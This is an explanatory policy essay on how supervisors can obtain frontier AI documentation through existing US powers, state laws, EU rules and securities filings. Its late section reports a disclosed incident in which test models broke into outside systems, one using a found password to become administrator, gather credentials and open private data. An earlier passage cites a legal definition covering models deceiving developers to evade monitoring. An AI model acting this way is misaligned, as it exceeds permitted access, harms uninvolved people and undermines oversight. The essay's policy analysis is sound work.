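# How regulators can see frontier AI documentation without a separate registration regime

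## What supervisors want to see, and what counts as registration

Frontier AI documentation is the body of written records that a developer keeps about its most capable AI models: how it built them, which tests it ran, what dangers it looked for, and what went wrong once people were using them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level, and statutes usually mark the class off by the amount of computation that went into training. Developers publish part of this documentation and keep the rest. The part they keep is often what matters most to a supervisor, meaning a public body with a legal duty to oversee a firm, a product or a market. (Regulator is another word for the same thing.)

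A supervisor can read a developer's risk assessment for a new model only if a law, a contract or the developer's consent gives it access. The supervisor may have a general power to demand records from firms in its field. A statute may require the developer to submit the assessment or keep it ready for inspection. Or the developer may agree to show it. None of these channels obviously depends on the developer having first joined an official list or obtained permission to operate. Some people think a supervisor needs such a list anyway. Whether they are right depends on which documents the supervisor needs and on what "registration" means, since lawmakers and scholars use the word loosely.

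### The documents

The baseline is the system card, or model card, a report published alongside a new model that describes its intended uses, its test results and the risks the developer found. American state laws have built on this practice. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish summaries of its risk assessments. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the developer can do this in a system card, which it may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text that the state Senate passed, takes a similar approach and lists the contents: release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and, for large developers, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments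 and the results. The act defines catastrophic risk roughly as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

So the public gets summaries, with redactions. Six kinds of record lie behind or beside them.

The technical description explains how the developer built and tested the model. The EU's AI Act divides this material by reader. *Article 53* (European Commission) requires developers to keep full technical documentation and hand it over on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Companies that build products on the model get a separate package, and the public gets a summary of the training content. A supervisor with the full file can check the public claims against it. Supervisors also need old versions,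 because an investigator looking into a harm from last year needs the description as it stood then. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reports that signatories of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which developers use to show that they comply with the Act, keep every earlier version for ten years after the model reaches the market.

The training and compute record is legally the most important because it determines whether the law applies. The Illinois General Assembly sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by reward) towards the total, as well as the original run. A model can therefore cross the threshold some time after its developer first trained it. Yet the itemised contents of the Illinois public report do not include compute, even though the supervisor needs this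 record to know whether it has a right to the others.

Full evaluation results consist of the set-up of each test, the scores, the failed runs and whatever outside testers reported. Supervisors can use them to examine whether a test could have found the danger, whereas a summary gives only the developer's conclusions. A supervisor who sees only a one-line score can't tell whether a model that failed a test of weapons knowledge lacks the knowledge or whether the testers gave it poor tools and too few attempts.

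Unlike a system card, which covers one model, a safety framework covers the whole company. It sets out the capability thresholds that concern the developer, the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches them, and how it decides on release. California and Illinois make large developers publish their frameworks, so a supervisor can read all but the redacted parts online. Kyrychenko and colleagues report that signatories of the EU Code give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. The framework is mainly useful as a standard for judging the company's conduct. Under *Public Act 0538*, the Illinois law as enacted, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, and nobody can establish such a breach without comparing the framework with the company's other records of what it did.

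Internal-use risk assessments cover models that the developer's own staff and systems use, sometimes long before release and sometimes without any release. These models may have no system card. Illinois requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a model, and the Illinois General Assembly defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only internally triggers no public report. Large developers in Illinois must instead send the state a summary of any internal-use assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) likewise requires a summary to be sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and current state guidance sets quarterly deadlines for summaries there,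 according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The supervisor in the opening example wanted to read a risk assessment, but the routine filing in all three states would provide only the developer's summary of one.

The last item is the incident record. A system card is written when the model is released and cannot cover later events, so these laws add a duty to report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that California requires a report within 15 days of discovering an incident, stating its nature, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. Illinois allows 72 hours. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths or injuries resulting from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade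 monitoring, even if nobody is injured, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The Illinois report only has to contain a date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement". The developer keeps the logs and the internal investigation unless the supervisor has a separate right to ask for them.

### Reading, testing and inspecting

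A supervisor who reads documents depends on what the developer chose to write down. Testing means that officials or their contractors run the model themselves and watch how it behaves, which takes access to the model, computing capacity and people who know how to do it. Inspection means going to the offices or the data centre to check, for example, whether the access controls described in the framework exist. These are separate rights, so a law can let supervisors read documents without giving them the right to test the model or inspect the premises.

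Reading documents and testing systems also impose different burdens. A developer can answer a document request by sending a file, and public bodies have often lacked the staff to do much more than read it. Writing before the state laws above, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues judged in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that no US agency was well placed or well resourced to audit AI systems. New York is trying to fill that gap with a new centre at Binghamton University. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the centre will both evaluate advanced systems independently and help the state's new AI office review companies' safety frameworks.

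Where an activity takes place does not determine what kind of activity it is. An outside auditor is still only reading documents when, as Illinois allows, a developer requires the auditor to read sensitive papers on the company's premises without taking notes or copies away.

### Four questions

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) treat registration and reporting as a single building block that gives regulators visibility, and licensing as one possible way to enforce safety standards. Guha and colleagues separate disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, though they also find that these conventional categories are malleable. The first grouping is reasonable for listing what a regulator might need, but it doesn't help answer whether reporting can work without registration, because it combines the two.

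Production on request means a developer keeps documentation ready and hands it over when the supervisor asks. A filing is documentation that the developer sends unprompted, at a set time or after a set event. A notification is a one-off notice that a model or developer meets a legal threshold. Registration is a developer's duty to enter its identity, and sometimes its models, on an official list, usually with renewal and a penalty for failing to register. Licensing makes an activity unlawful until an authority approves it.

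Statutes seldom use only one of these, and their headings can mislead. Four questions help classify a duty regardless of its label: who must act first, whether there is a standing list, what happens if there is no response, and whether the developer may continue in the meantime.

| Duty | Who moves first | Standing list | What follows from silence | May activity proceed meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
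| Production on request | The supervisor | Not needed | Nothing, until a request goes unanswered | Yes |
| Filing | The developer, on a date or after an event | Not needed, though filings pile up | A breach if a filing was due | Yes |
| Notification | The developer, once, on meeting a threshold | Possible, as a by-product | A breach; the supervisor may also act on its own knowledge | Yes |
| Registration | The developer, and again at each renewal | Yes; this is the point of it | Absence from the list is itself the breach | Yes, once the developer has sent in its details |
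| Licensing | The developer, by applying | Usually, of those with approval | No approval, so the activity is unlawful | No |

The column on silence is the most important. If developers must hand over documents only on request, a developer that no official has heard of breaks no rule by keeping quiet. If the law requires a filing after an incident, silence may mean that nothing happened or that somebody hid it. A register removes a different doubt, because a company that should be on it and isn't is in violation for that reason alone. An official can check by looking up the company's name, but somebody still has to notice that it is missing.

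A developer completes registration by submitting its details, but it needs an official's approval to get a licence. The official may refuse or take a year to decide.

### Two borderline cases

The EU has a notification system that also produces a public list. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold for "systemic risk", the AI Act's class for the most advanced models, or of it becoming known that the model will do so. The Commission then publishes a list of such models. On the four questions, the provider must act first, there is a standing list, failing to notify is a breach, and the article contains no waiting period or approval. Only the list resembles registration, and even there the provider does not renew its entry each year, and the Commission can designate and add a model it discovers for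 itself. Readers who count any official list as a register will disagree, and the second question, taken alone, supports their view.

Illinois does the reverse, requiring registration under a milder heading. From January 1, 2027, Section 18 of the Illinois General Assembly's enacted law, titled "Large frontier developer disclosure", forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and a fee paid. The developer must renew the statement every year, and the state publishes a list of those who have filed. Failing to file carries a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue at which the rule applies to a company. The ban on operating without a filing resembles a licensing requirement, but the section gives the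 agency no power to refuse a statement and lists only financial sanctions. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes a closely similar duty in New York, where developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the supervisor's costs, and the state itself tells them to register.

The Illinois statement lists the developer's names, addresses, principal owners and three contacts, and contains nothing about any model. A supervisor can use it to contact the developer but needs another provision for the right to read a risk assessment. The EU notice contains a little more, since the provider has to show that the model meets the threshold, but the provider still hands over the full technical file only on request.

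That gap explains why people who agree that supervisors should see the documents disagree about how. Some think the information powers that US agencies already hold are enough, or that filings to securities, medical and financial regulators already contain much of what is needed. The EU mainly requires developers to produce documents on request, while California requires filings but has no register. Some defend voluntary access, but critics say it turns into licensing that no legislature enacted. Others would send in independent auditors who report to the regulator. Advocates of a register of developers or models oppose all of these approaches. The dispute is over whether a supervisor without a register can find the right developer in time, and whether the law lets it obtain, protect and share the documents.

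## The case for the information powers US agencies already hold

On this view, Congress gave regulators the powers they need decades ago. Several federal agencies can already order companies, including AI developers, to answer questions and hand over records, and a company doesn't have to be registered first. A new regime for frontier documentation would mostly duplicate these powers, and the government would have to build it, staff it and defend it in court.

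Besides saving money, relying on existing powers is practical because frontier developers are few and easy to identify. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls and surveys defence industries, estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds it was proposing for AI reporting. An official can write to 15 companies without a register. A general power to request information is also likely to stay useful longer than a statute that fixes what developers must document, because the official can change the questions as the models change.

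Agencies can also use existing powers quickly. On October 30, 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information on frontier models, and BIS issued a mandatory survey 88 days later. By contrast, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, warned in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* that substantial new federal legislation might be many months or even years away.

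### How section 705 works

The broadest of these powers is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president steer private industry for national defence. It allows the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act. This includes requiring reports, ordering people to keep records, inspecting books, premises and property, and taking sworn testimony. The section plainly covers reading documents and inspecting sites, but it doesn't mention running a company's model to test it. A government lawyer might try to argue that such a test counts as inspecting property.

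BIS uses the power on the president's behalf. A 2012 executive order delegated it to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS. BIS chooses an industry, explains why the government needs to know about it for national defence, and sends the companies a survey they must answer. The Act defines national defence widely enough to include energy production, homeland security, space and critical infrastructure protection. It also expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, and most past uses of section 705 have been such studies.

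A company that refuses to provide information risks prosecution. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $10,000, and the statute also allows up to a year in prison for a wilful refusal. The fine alone would hardly deter a frontier developer. Illinois's penalty for an unfiled disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, which exceeds that amount after ten days. Most of the federal deterrent comes from the prison term, but prosecutors would have to prove that the refusal was wilful.

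Section 705 protects companies' confidentiality by barring the government from publishing the information it collects from them unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence.

Documents about a chatbot's safety have no obvious link to national defence, but BIS argued in 2024 that there is one. Makers of aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software already build AI models into their products, and they will need the most advanced models to stay competitive. The government therefore needs to know who is developing such models, how the developers tested them, and how well they guard them. An unreliable model in a weapon could kill people, and an enemy could disable or manipulate a poorly protected one. The government also needs the results of tests of whether the models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so that it can prepare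 for adversaries who use them.

Each step is plausible, and together they cover most of what a safety supervisor would want, but only as information about industrial capacity. A supervisor would struggle to use the same steps to find out how a model treats lonely teenagers.

### One real trial

The government has used section 705 on frontier AI once. *Executive Order 14110*, whose text AGORA preserves as *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), directed the Commerce Department to require information "on an ongoing basis" from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were broad, very large models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing serious risks to security or public health. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report.

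The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with a survey on January 26, 2024. Without a register to work from, it sent the questions to companies it had itself identified as developing or planning frontier AI models. This is the best evidence for relying on the powers agencies already hold, although nobody outside government can check whether BIS found every company it should have.

In September 2024 BIS proposed to turn the survey into an ongoing reporting requirement. It would apply to anyone who either trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or acquired a computing cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had machines linked at more than 300 gigabits a second. The proposal raised the network speed from the executive order's interim threshold of 100 gigabits a second and dropped the order's condition that the machines be in a single data centre.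 BIS left models trained mainly on biological data, which had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations under the order, to a separate survey.

A company above either threshold would have to email BIS on the fifteenth of January, April, July and October, reporting what it had done in the past quarter and what it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers and seven days to clarify unclear ones.

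A developer that plans to start a large training run in September would have to declare it by April 15. If BIS sent its questions within two weeks, BIS would have the answers by the end of May, more than three months before training began. But if a developer decided on April 16 to start a run the next week, its next notification would not be due until July 15. Its answers would be due a month or more after that, when the model might already be finished. The proposal also set no deadline for BIS to send its questions.

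The proposal required BIS to ask about training activities and their security, who owned and held the model weights and how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests (attempts by testers to make the model misbehave) and the company's response to them. BIS could add questions on anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security. These topics covered the training and compute record and much of the evaluation record, and the last could have extended to internal risk assessments and incidents.

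The trigger was well chosen because the duty began with training rather than release. It would therefore have covered a model that a company used only internally, the case in which Illinois requires no public report. But the duty applied only to American citizens and companies and to people located in the United States, so a laboratory in Hangzhou or Paris could release a model to American users without reporting to BIS. The executive order tried to narrow this gap by telling the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

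BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. With 15 respondents, that would be about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. This is a small burden for a company that can pay for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. BIS also planned to use a survey clearance it already held under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the law that governs federal questionnaires.

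One feature of the proposal complicates the case for doing without a register. After notifying BIS of a qualifying activity, a company would have had to write to the agency in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to say that it had nothing to report. BIS would thus have had a running list of every company active above the thresholds in roughly the past two years. This was still a filing duty rather than registration, because there was no fee or published list and a company had to come forward only once it had something to declare. But to get regular information instead of a single snapshot, an agency with one of the widest information powers in American law proposed that developers identify themselves and keep reporting.

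Before the proposal appeared, LawAI had also singled out the indefinite duty to report as new and unusual. BIS's earlier surveys each recorded an industry at one moment, and it had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. LawAI noted that when President George H. W. Bush reauthorised the Act in 1992, he objected that collecting industrial data this way in peacetime would intrude on the people who own and work in American businesses. His objection has no legal force, but it shows that resistance to the power predates its use on AI.

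Critics of the executive order also objected that the Act concerns production, not restriction, and that AI is not a national emergency. LawAI thought both objections legally dubious, and the first applies poorly to a duty that restricted nothing and only required companies to write things down. Whether the Act allows a continuing duty is a harder question. Section 705 lets the president "require such reports and the keeping of such records", which doesn't seem limited to a single occasion, but no company had sued when LawAI wrote, and the order ended before the courts could settle the question.

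President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before BIS had finalised the rule. The proposal cited the order among its legal authorities, and its stated purpose, carrying out the order's instructions, disappeared with the revocation. The revocation did not change Section 705. Any president could direct BIS to send the same questions again or tell it to stop.

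### Whether the Act is in force

The Defense Production Act has had a sunset clause from the beginning, and most of its powers will expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the sections that are exempt from expiry, and section 705, which contains the power to demand documents, is not among them.

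The Defense Production Act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress did not renew it until November, when it extended the Act to January 30, 2026. The annual defence authorisation law then extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). If the BIS rule had been in effect that autumn, the agency would have had no authority to require the notification due on October 15, 2025.

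The latest extension of the Defense Production Act, in a stopgap spending law, moved its expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law in early September, after votes of 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House. A trade association's summary, ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, confirms the extension.

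The administration has used the Act since then. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported that President Trump invoked its financing powers for those purposes on October 22. In November, according to Newsroom America, BIS and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on the obstacles to 3D printing for defence. BIS has usually relied on section 705 for such surveys. It could also question 15 companies about frontier models if directed to do so.

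A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until September 30, 2031 and raise the maximum fine for refusing information from $10,000 to $100,000. It would raise the fine for breaching confidentiality by the same amount, which may matter more to developers. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but the Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate as of August. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another short extension, into January or March 2027, among the likely outcomes of the December deadline.

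Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, so the Act will probably survive in the long run. But gaps between renewals are still a concern for a supervisor who needs a reply every quarter.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has permanent powers to gather information and has repeatedly used them on AI companies.

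Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission order companies to file special reports with written answers to specific questions about their business, conduct and practices, even if it does not suspect anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, asking about the terms of cloud companies' large investments in AI developers, the rights the investors received, and the deals' effect on competition. The companies had 45 days to respond. FTC staff published a report in January 2025.

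In September 2025, the FTC issued a second set of orders that came closer to covering safety documentation. They went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, and concerned chatbots that act as companions. Among other things, the FTC asked how the companies measured, tested and monitored harm to children before and after release. It was able to ask these questions about evaluation records without a register or a new statute.

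The FTC investigates possible violations using civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas and can cover documents, written answers and testimony. If a company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had received a demand about 20 pages long, covering how the company trained its models, how it dealt with false statements about real people, and a security incident that had exposed users' data.

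On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide probe of AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the probe had been under way for weeks. It supports the claim that agencies can use their existing powers to investigate the leading developers when they want to.

These powers don't give regulators documents on a schedule. The FTC chooses the subject and timing of each study, and a year can be a long wait when several generations of models may appear in that time. The agency's questions also depend on its remit, and a developer's undisclosed test of whether its model helps people build a biological weapon is not obviously a consumer protection matter. Because the FTC can treat a false assurance as a deceptive practice, it can more easily reach a developer that has told the public its model is safe, or has published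 a safety framework and then ignored it, than one that has promised little.

### Contracts, and a possible federal standard

As a customer, the government can also ask for documents as a condition of buying. In a December 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain at least four things when they buy large language models: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report problems. Agencies can ask for more about training and evaluations where they need it, though the memorandum discourages them from demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data.

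A supervisor would learn little from this material. The card is usually public already. The memorandum was also written to carry out a presidential order against ideological bias in AI, so an agency following it will look harder at whether a chatbot is neutral than at whether it could help someone attack a power grid. In principle, agencies could ask for full test results and incident records in their contracts. LawAI considers conditions on federal funding one of the more promising existing authorities, and notes that the government could attach them to its purchases and subsidies under the Defense Production Act.

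Contract conditions bind only developers that sell to the government, and they don't necessarily cover models a vendor keeps for internal use or is still training. A developer that finds the documentation requirements too intrusive can also decline the contract, which may be an easy choice if it earns tens of billions of dollars from private customers.

In theory, an administration could use the Defense Production Act to get around a developer's refusal. Title I allows the president to make companies accept and prioritise federal contracts that national defence requires, and the administration could write disclosure into the terms of such a contract. LawAI thinks using Title I to regulate AI developers would be unprecedentedly aggressive and is unlikely. It notes that officials used the priorities power in its traditional way during the pandemic, to get more masks and ventilators made. H.R.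 7688 would make it even harder to use Title I for disclosure by limiting it to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

Another federal option is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, radio and broadcasting. In December 2025 President Trump ordered its chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The chairman was to do this within 90 days after the Commerce Department had identified the state AI laws it considered too onerous. Developers would not have to file anything unless the FCC adopted a final rule, and opponents would have a good argument in court that Congress gave the FCC authority over communications networks, not over companies that train models.

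The proceeding is also hard to reconcile with the claim that existing powers are enough. If a federal standard replaced California's or Illinois's filing duties with lighter ones, supervisors would have fewer documents than they have now. A standard that matched those duties would itself be a new reporting regime, adopted by an agency instead of by Congress.

### LawAI's ranking and its "no"

LawAI's survey of these powers is the most thorough so far. It ranks eleven groups of authorities by likely usefulness. The Defense Production Act comes first, followed by export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (which lets the president regulate foreign transactions during a declared emergency), conditions on federal funding and the FTC's consumer protection powers. Much further down are the Atomic Energy Act, copyright and antitrust law, and the programme that controls dangerous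 pathogens. LawAI included implausible candidates to avoid missing any authority that might apply. It did not estimate how likely each authority was to survive a lawsuit, because that would depend on how an agency used it.

LawAI's short answer to whether the existing authorities could together make a complete regime is "no", and advocates of new legislation can fairly quote it. But the question covered more than access to documents. LawAI was asking whether the government could track and license both the hardware for frontier AI and the creation of models, and license their release. The old statutes fall short on licensing, and LawAI also thinks a president should not act on licensing without Congress. Reading a developer's records is part of tracking, about which LawAI was much more encouraging. It noted that the government was already using the Defense Production Act to track the creation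 of models and was reasonably likely to use it again in some form.

Much of that is now out of date. The government stopped using the Act to track frontier models when the executive order ended, leaving one survey and an unfinished rule. The Act, which LawAI said would expire in September 2025, has since lapsed once and had three short extensions. The FTC, fifth on the list, has done more with AI companies than BIS has. California, New York and Illinois have passed the legislation that LawAI thought might be years away, but Congress has not.

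The state laws weaken the charge of duplication. A California or Illinois official who wants a developer's risk assessment can't use Section 705, which belongs to the president, or the FTC's powers, and has no say in whether federal officials use them. State laws also require developers to file without being asked, whereas every federal power described here except a contract depends on an official deciding to ask. Between the revocation of the executive order in January 2025 and the companion chatbot orders that September, no official is known to have used those powers to demand a frontier developer's safety records.

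## The case for filings that already reach securities, medical and financial regulators

Companies already send regulators many documents without being individually asked. Companies that sell shares to the public describe their business and risks to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Medical device makers show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that their devices are safe and effective. Banks give examiners access to their records and are responsible for the firms they outsource to. Frontier developers now raise money from the public and sell models to companies in regulated industries, so on this view their documentation can be included in existing filings. The regulators who receive this information already have staff, budgets and settled rules on trade secrets. They also don't need a list of AI developers, because their oversight starts with the share offering, the device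 or the bank.

In June 2024, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, and Governing for Impact, a regulatory policy group, published the widest inventory of statutes that might be used this way. They made more than 80 recommendations to the White House, the labour and education departments, the housing regulators and nine financial bodies, including the SEC and the Federal Reserve. They covered only a sample of agencies, which did not include the FDA.

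Most of the recommendations that the two groups' leaders highlighted concern companies that use AI. In *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law*, Klarman and Conner (2024) suggest that regulators could require credit agencies to explain AI's part in a credit score, or require banks to test and audit high-impact systems. Such rules would produce documents about a lender's system, but they would cover the developer's own files only if the lender had to obtain them.

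The Center for American Progress still wants new AI legislation, and its survey does not consider the risk that a court would strike down any given recommendation. The survey also predicted that the Supreme Court would stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own statutes, which the Court did later the same month. Judges now give less deference to an agency that stretches an old law to reach a model developer. The argument is therefore safer if it relies only on what the filings can include under current law.

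### What a company must tell investors

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. This registers only the shares. The company can't sell them until the SEC lets the statement take effect, so the process is close to a licence for the share sale, but the company can keep training and releasing models while it waits.

The SEC's disclosure rules require a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a risky investment, the trends and uncertainties that management knows about, and significant lawsuits. A catch-all rule also requires any further material fact needed to keep these disclosures from being misleading. None of these rules is specific to frontier AI. Once the company is listed, it updates most of this information in an annual report.

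Investors can sometimes sue over a misleading risk section. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent, over filings that described privacy failures as a possibility when, according to the investors, the company already knew of one. A developer whose model has already broken into someone else's computers therefore risks a similar lawsuit if its filings say only that a model might do so.

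Under Rule 418 of the Securities Act, SEC staff may also request information beyond what a company publishes. The rule expressly includes "engineering, management or similar reports" prepared in the past twelve months on broad aspects of the company's business or products. An internal risk assessment of a company's flagship model seems to fit. The material need not become part of the public filing, and the company can usually get it back if it asks when it submits the material. A similar rule covers annual reports.

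The best feature of the securities route is that it gives a federal agency non-public technical documents on request, without an AI statute or a list of developers. But the staff who would make the request are mostly lawyers and accountants checking whether a prospectus misleads investors, and no public record shows that they have ever asked a frontier developer for its safety evaluations. Evidence of whether they do may come soon. The SEC normally publishes its correspondence with a company no sooner than 20 business days after it finishes a review, which suggests mid-December 2026 at the earliest for Anthropic.

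A company can submit its S-1 confidentially at first, but AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* points out that the company must publish the statement and every earlier draft at least 15 days before it starts pitching to investors. A developer that wanted only officials to see a test result would therefore have to send it as supplemental material.

### What Anthropic's prospectus told the public

Anthropic is the only leading independent developer to have completed the whole process. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft. It filed publicly on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19 at a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

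*OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI submitted its own confidential draft in June without settling on a date. The Korea Times was still describing OpenAI as the industry's next big listing when Anthropic listed, so the public had learned nothing about safety from OpenAI's draft. The newspaper also called Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company, which is true only among companies that do little besides frontier AI. Alphabet and Meta have been listed for years, and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), went public in June.

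KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page S-1, against 38 in SpaceX's filing. Much of the risk section is general. Anthropic says that progress could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and that an accident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash against all of them. It calls the decision to release a model a judgement call, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, and concedes that people may get round its safeguards or switch them off by accident.

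Some passages in the prospectus are specific enough to interest a supervisor. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA*, an Argentine newspaper report, describes an incident on page 48 in which four Anthropic models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had designed the tests, and a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. The sessions involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one of them, an early version of a model, unable to finish an impossible task, used a password it had found to make itself an administrator on a stranger's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened one person's private information. Anthropic said it had told those affected and had found no sign that the models coordinated or tried to evade oversight.

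Diario Popular reports that, four pages later, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the initial training of a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft. The company also warned that the indicators it uses to track its own progress can lag, so it might notice a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. A supervisor who read those two passages would know to ask for the security review behind the delay and for the indicators.

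But the prospectus was a slow way to learn about the break-ins. Anthropic announced breaches of three organisations on July 30, as Anadolu Agency reported, and the public S-1 followed 88 days later. By comparison, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The prospectus does add legal weight, because investors can sue over a material misstatement in it, which they can't do in the same way over a blog post. However, the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator, including the SEC, has passed judgment on the document's accuracy or adequacy.

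Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic was. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the company, thinks it plays down the danger a good deal. In his close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he complains that existential risk appears only briefly and that Anthropic, to sound like a normal company, treats getting models to do what people intend as mostly an ordinary engineering problem. He also finds most of any S-1 to be repetitive boilerplate, which makes it harder for an official to find the two useful pages among 93.

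### Danger to shareholders and danger to everyone else

The problem with relying on securities filings is that the legal tests for what is "material" are based on what matters to investors. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important. In 1988 it said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how probable the event is and how large it would be for the company.

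For Anthropic, the second test compares the expected cost of an incident with a valuation of $2 trillion. Illinois treats $1 billion of damage in one incident as catastrophic, which is 0.05% of that valuation. If a new model had a 1% chance of causing such an incident, the expected cost would be $10 million, or 0.0005% of the company's value, even if Anthropic had to pay for all the damage. An investor could reasonably skip a paragraph disclosing that risk, but a supervisor who learned of it would want to see the model's tests the same day.

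Shareholders' losses are capped, however large the harm. If a model did $10 trillion of damage, they could lose at most their $2 trillion. Other people would bear the remaining $8 trillion, which the materiality test does not count.

The sums are too crude to settle what a company must disclose. SEC staff have long told companies not to rely on percentages alone, and a reasonable investor would care about the lawsuits, new laws and lost customers that follow a disaster. Anthropic also sells itself on safety, so a safety failure would hurt it more than it would hurt a company with a different pitch. That probably explains some of the detail in its risk factors, and it is a reason to expect less from the next developer to file. There is reason to expect even less from a conglomerate such as Alphabet, because its advertising business is far larger than the losses most laboratory failures could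 cause.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes the same complaint from the point of view of the people harmed. He is a business dean at Tufts University who keeps a register of 103 AI risks with Oxfam, drawn from investigations, court cases, and news and technical reports. Comparing the prospectus with that register, he says the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills among people who rely on it. He finds that it includes catastrophic risk and rogue agents, but as possible costs to Anthropic.

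His remedy is a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", based on Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company that must weigh the interests of people it affects alongside its shareholders' profits. Delaware already requires these companies to issue a periodic statement on how they have served those people. He says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. The proposal would be voluntary unless a legislature adopted it, and it would not cover developers with ordinary charters.

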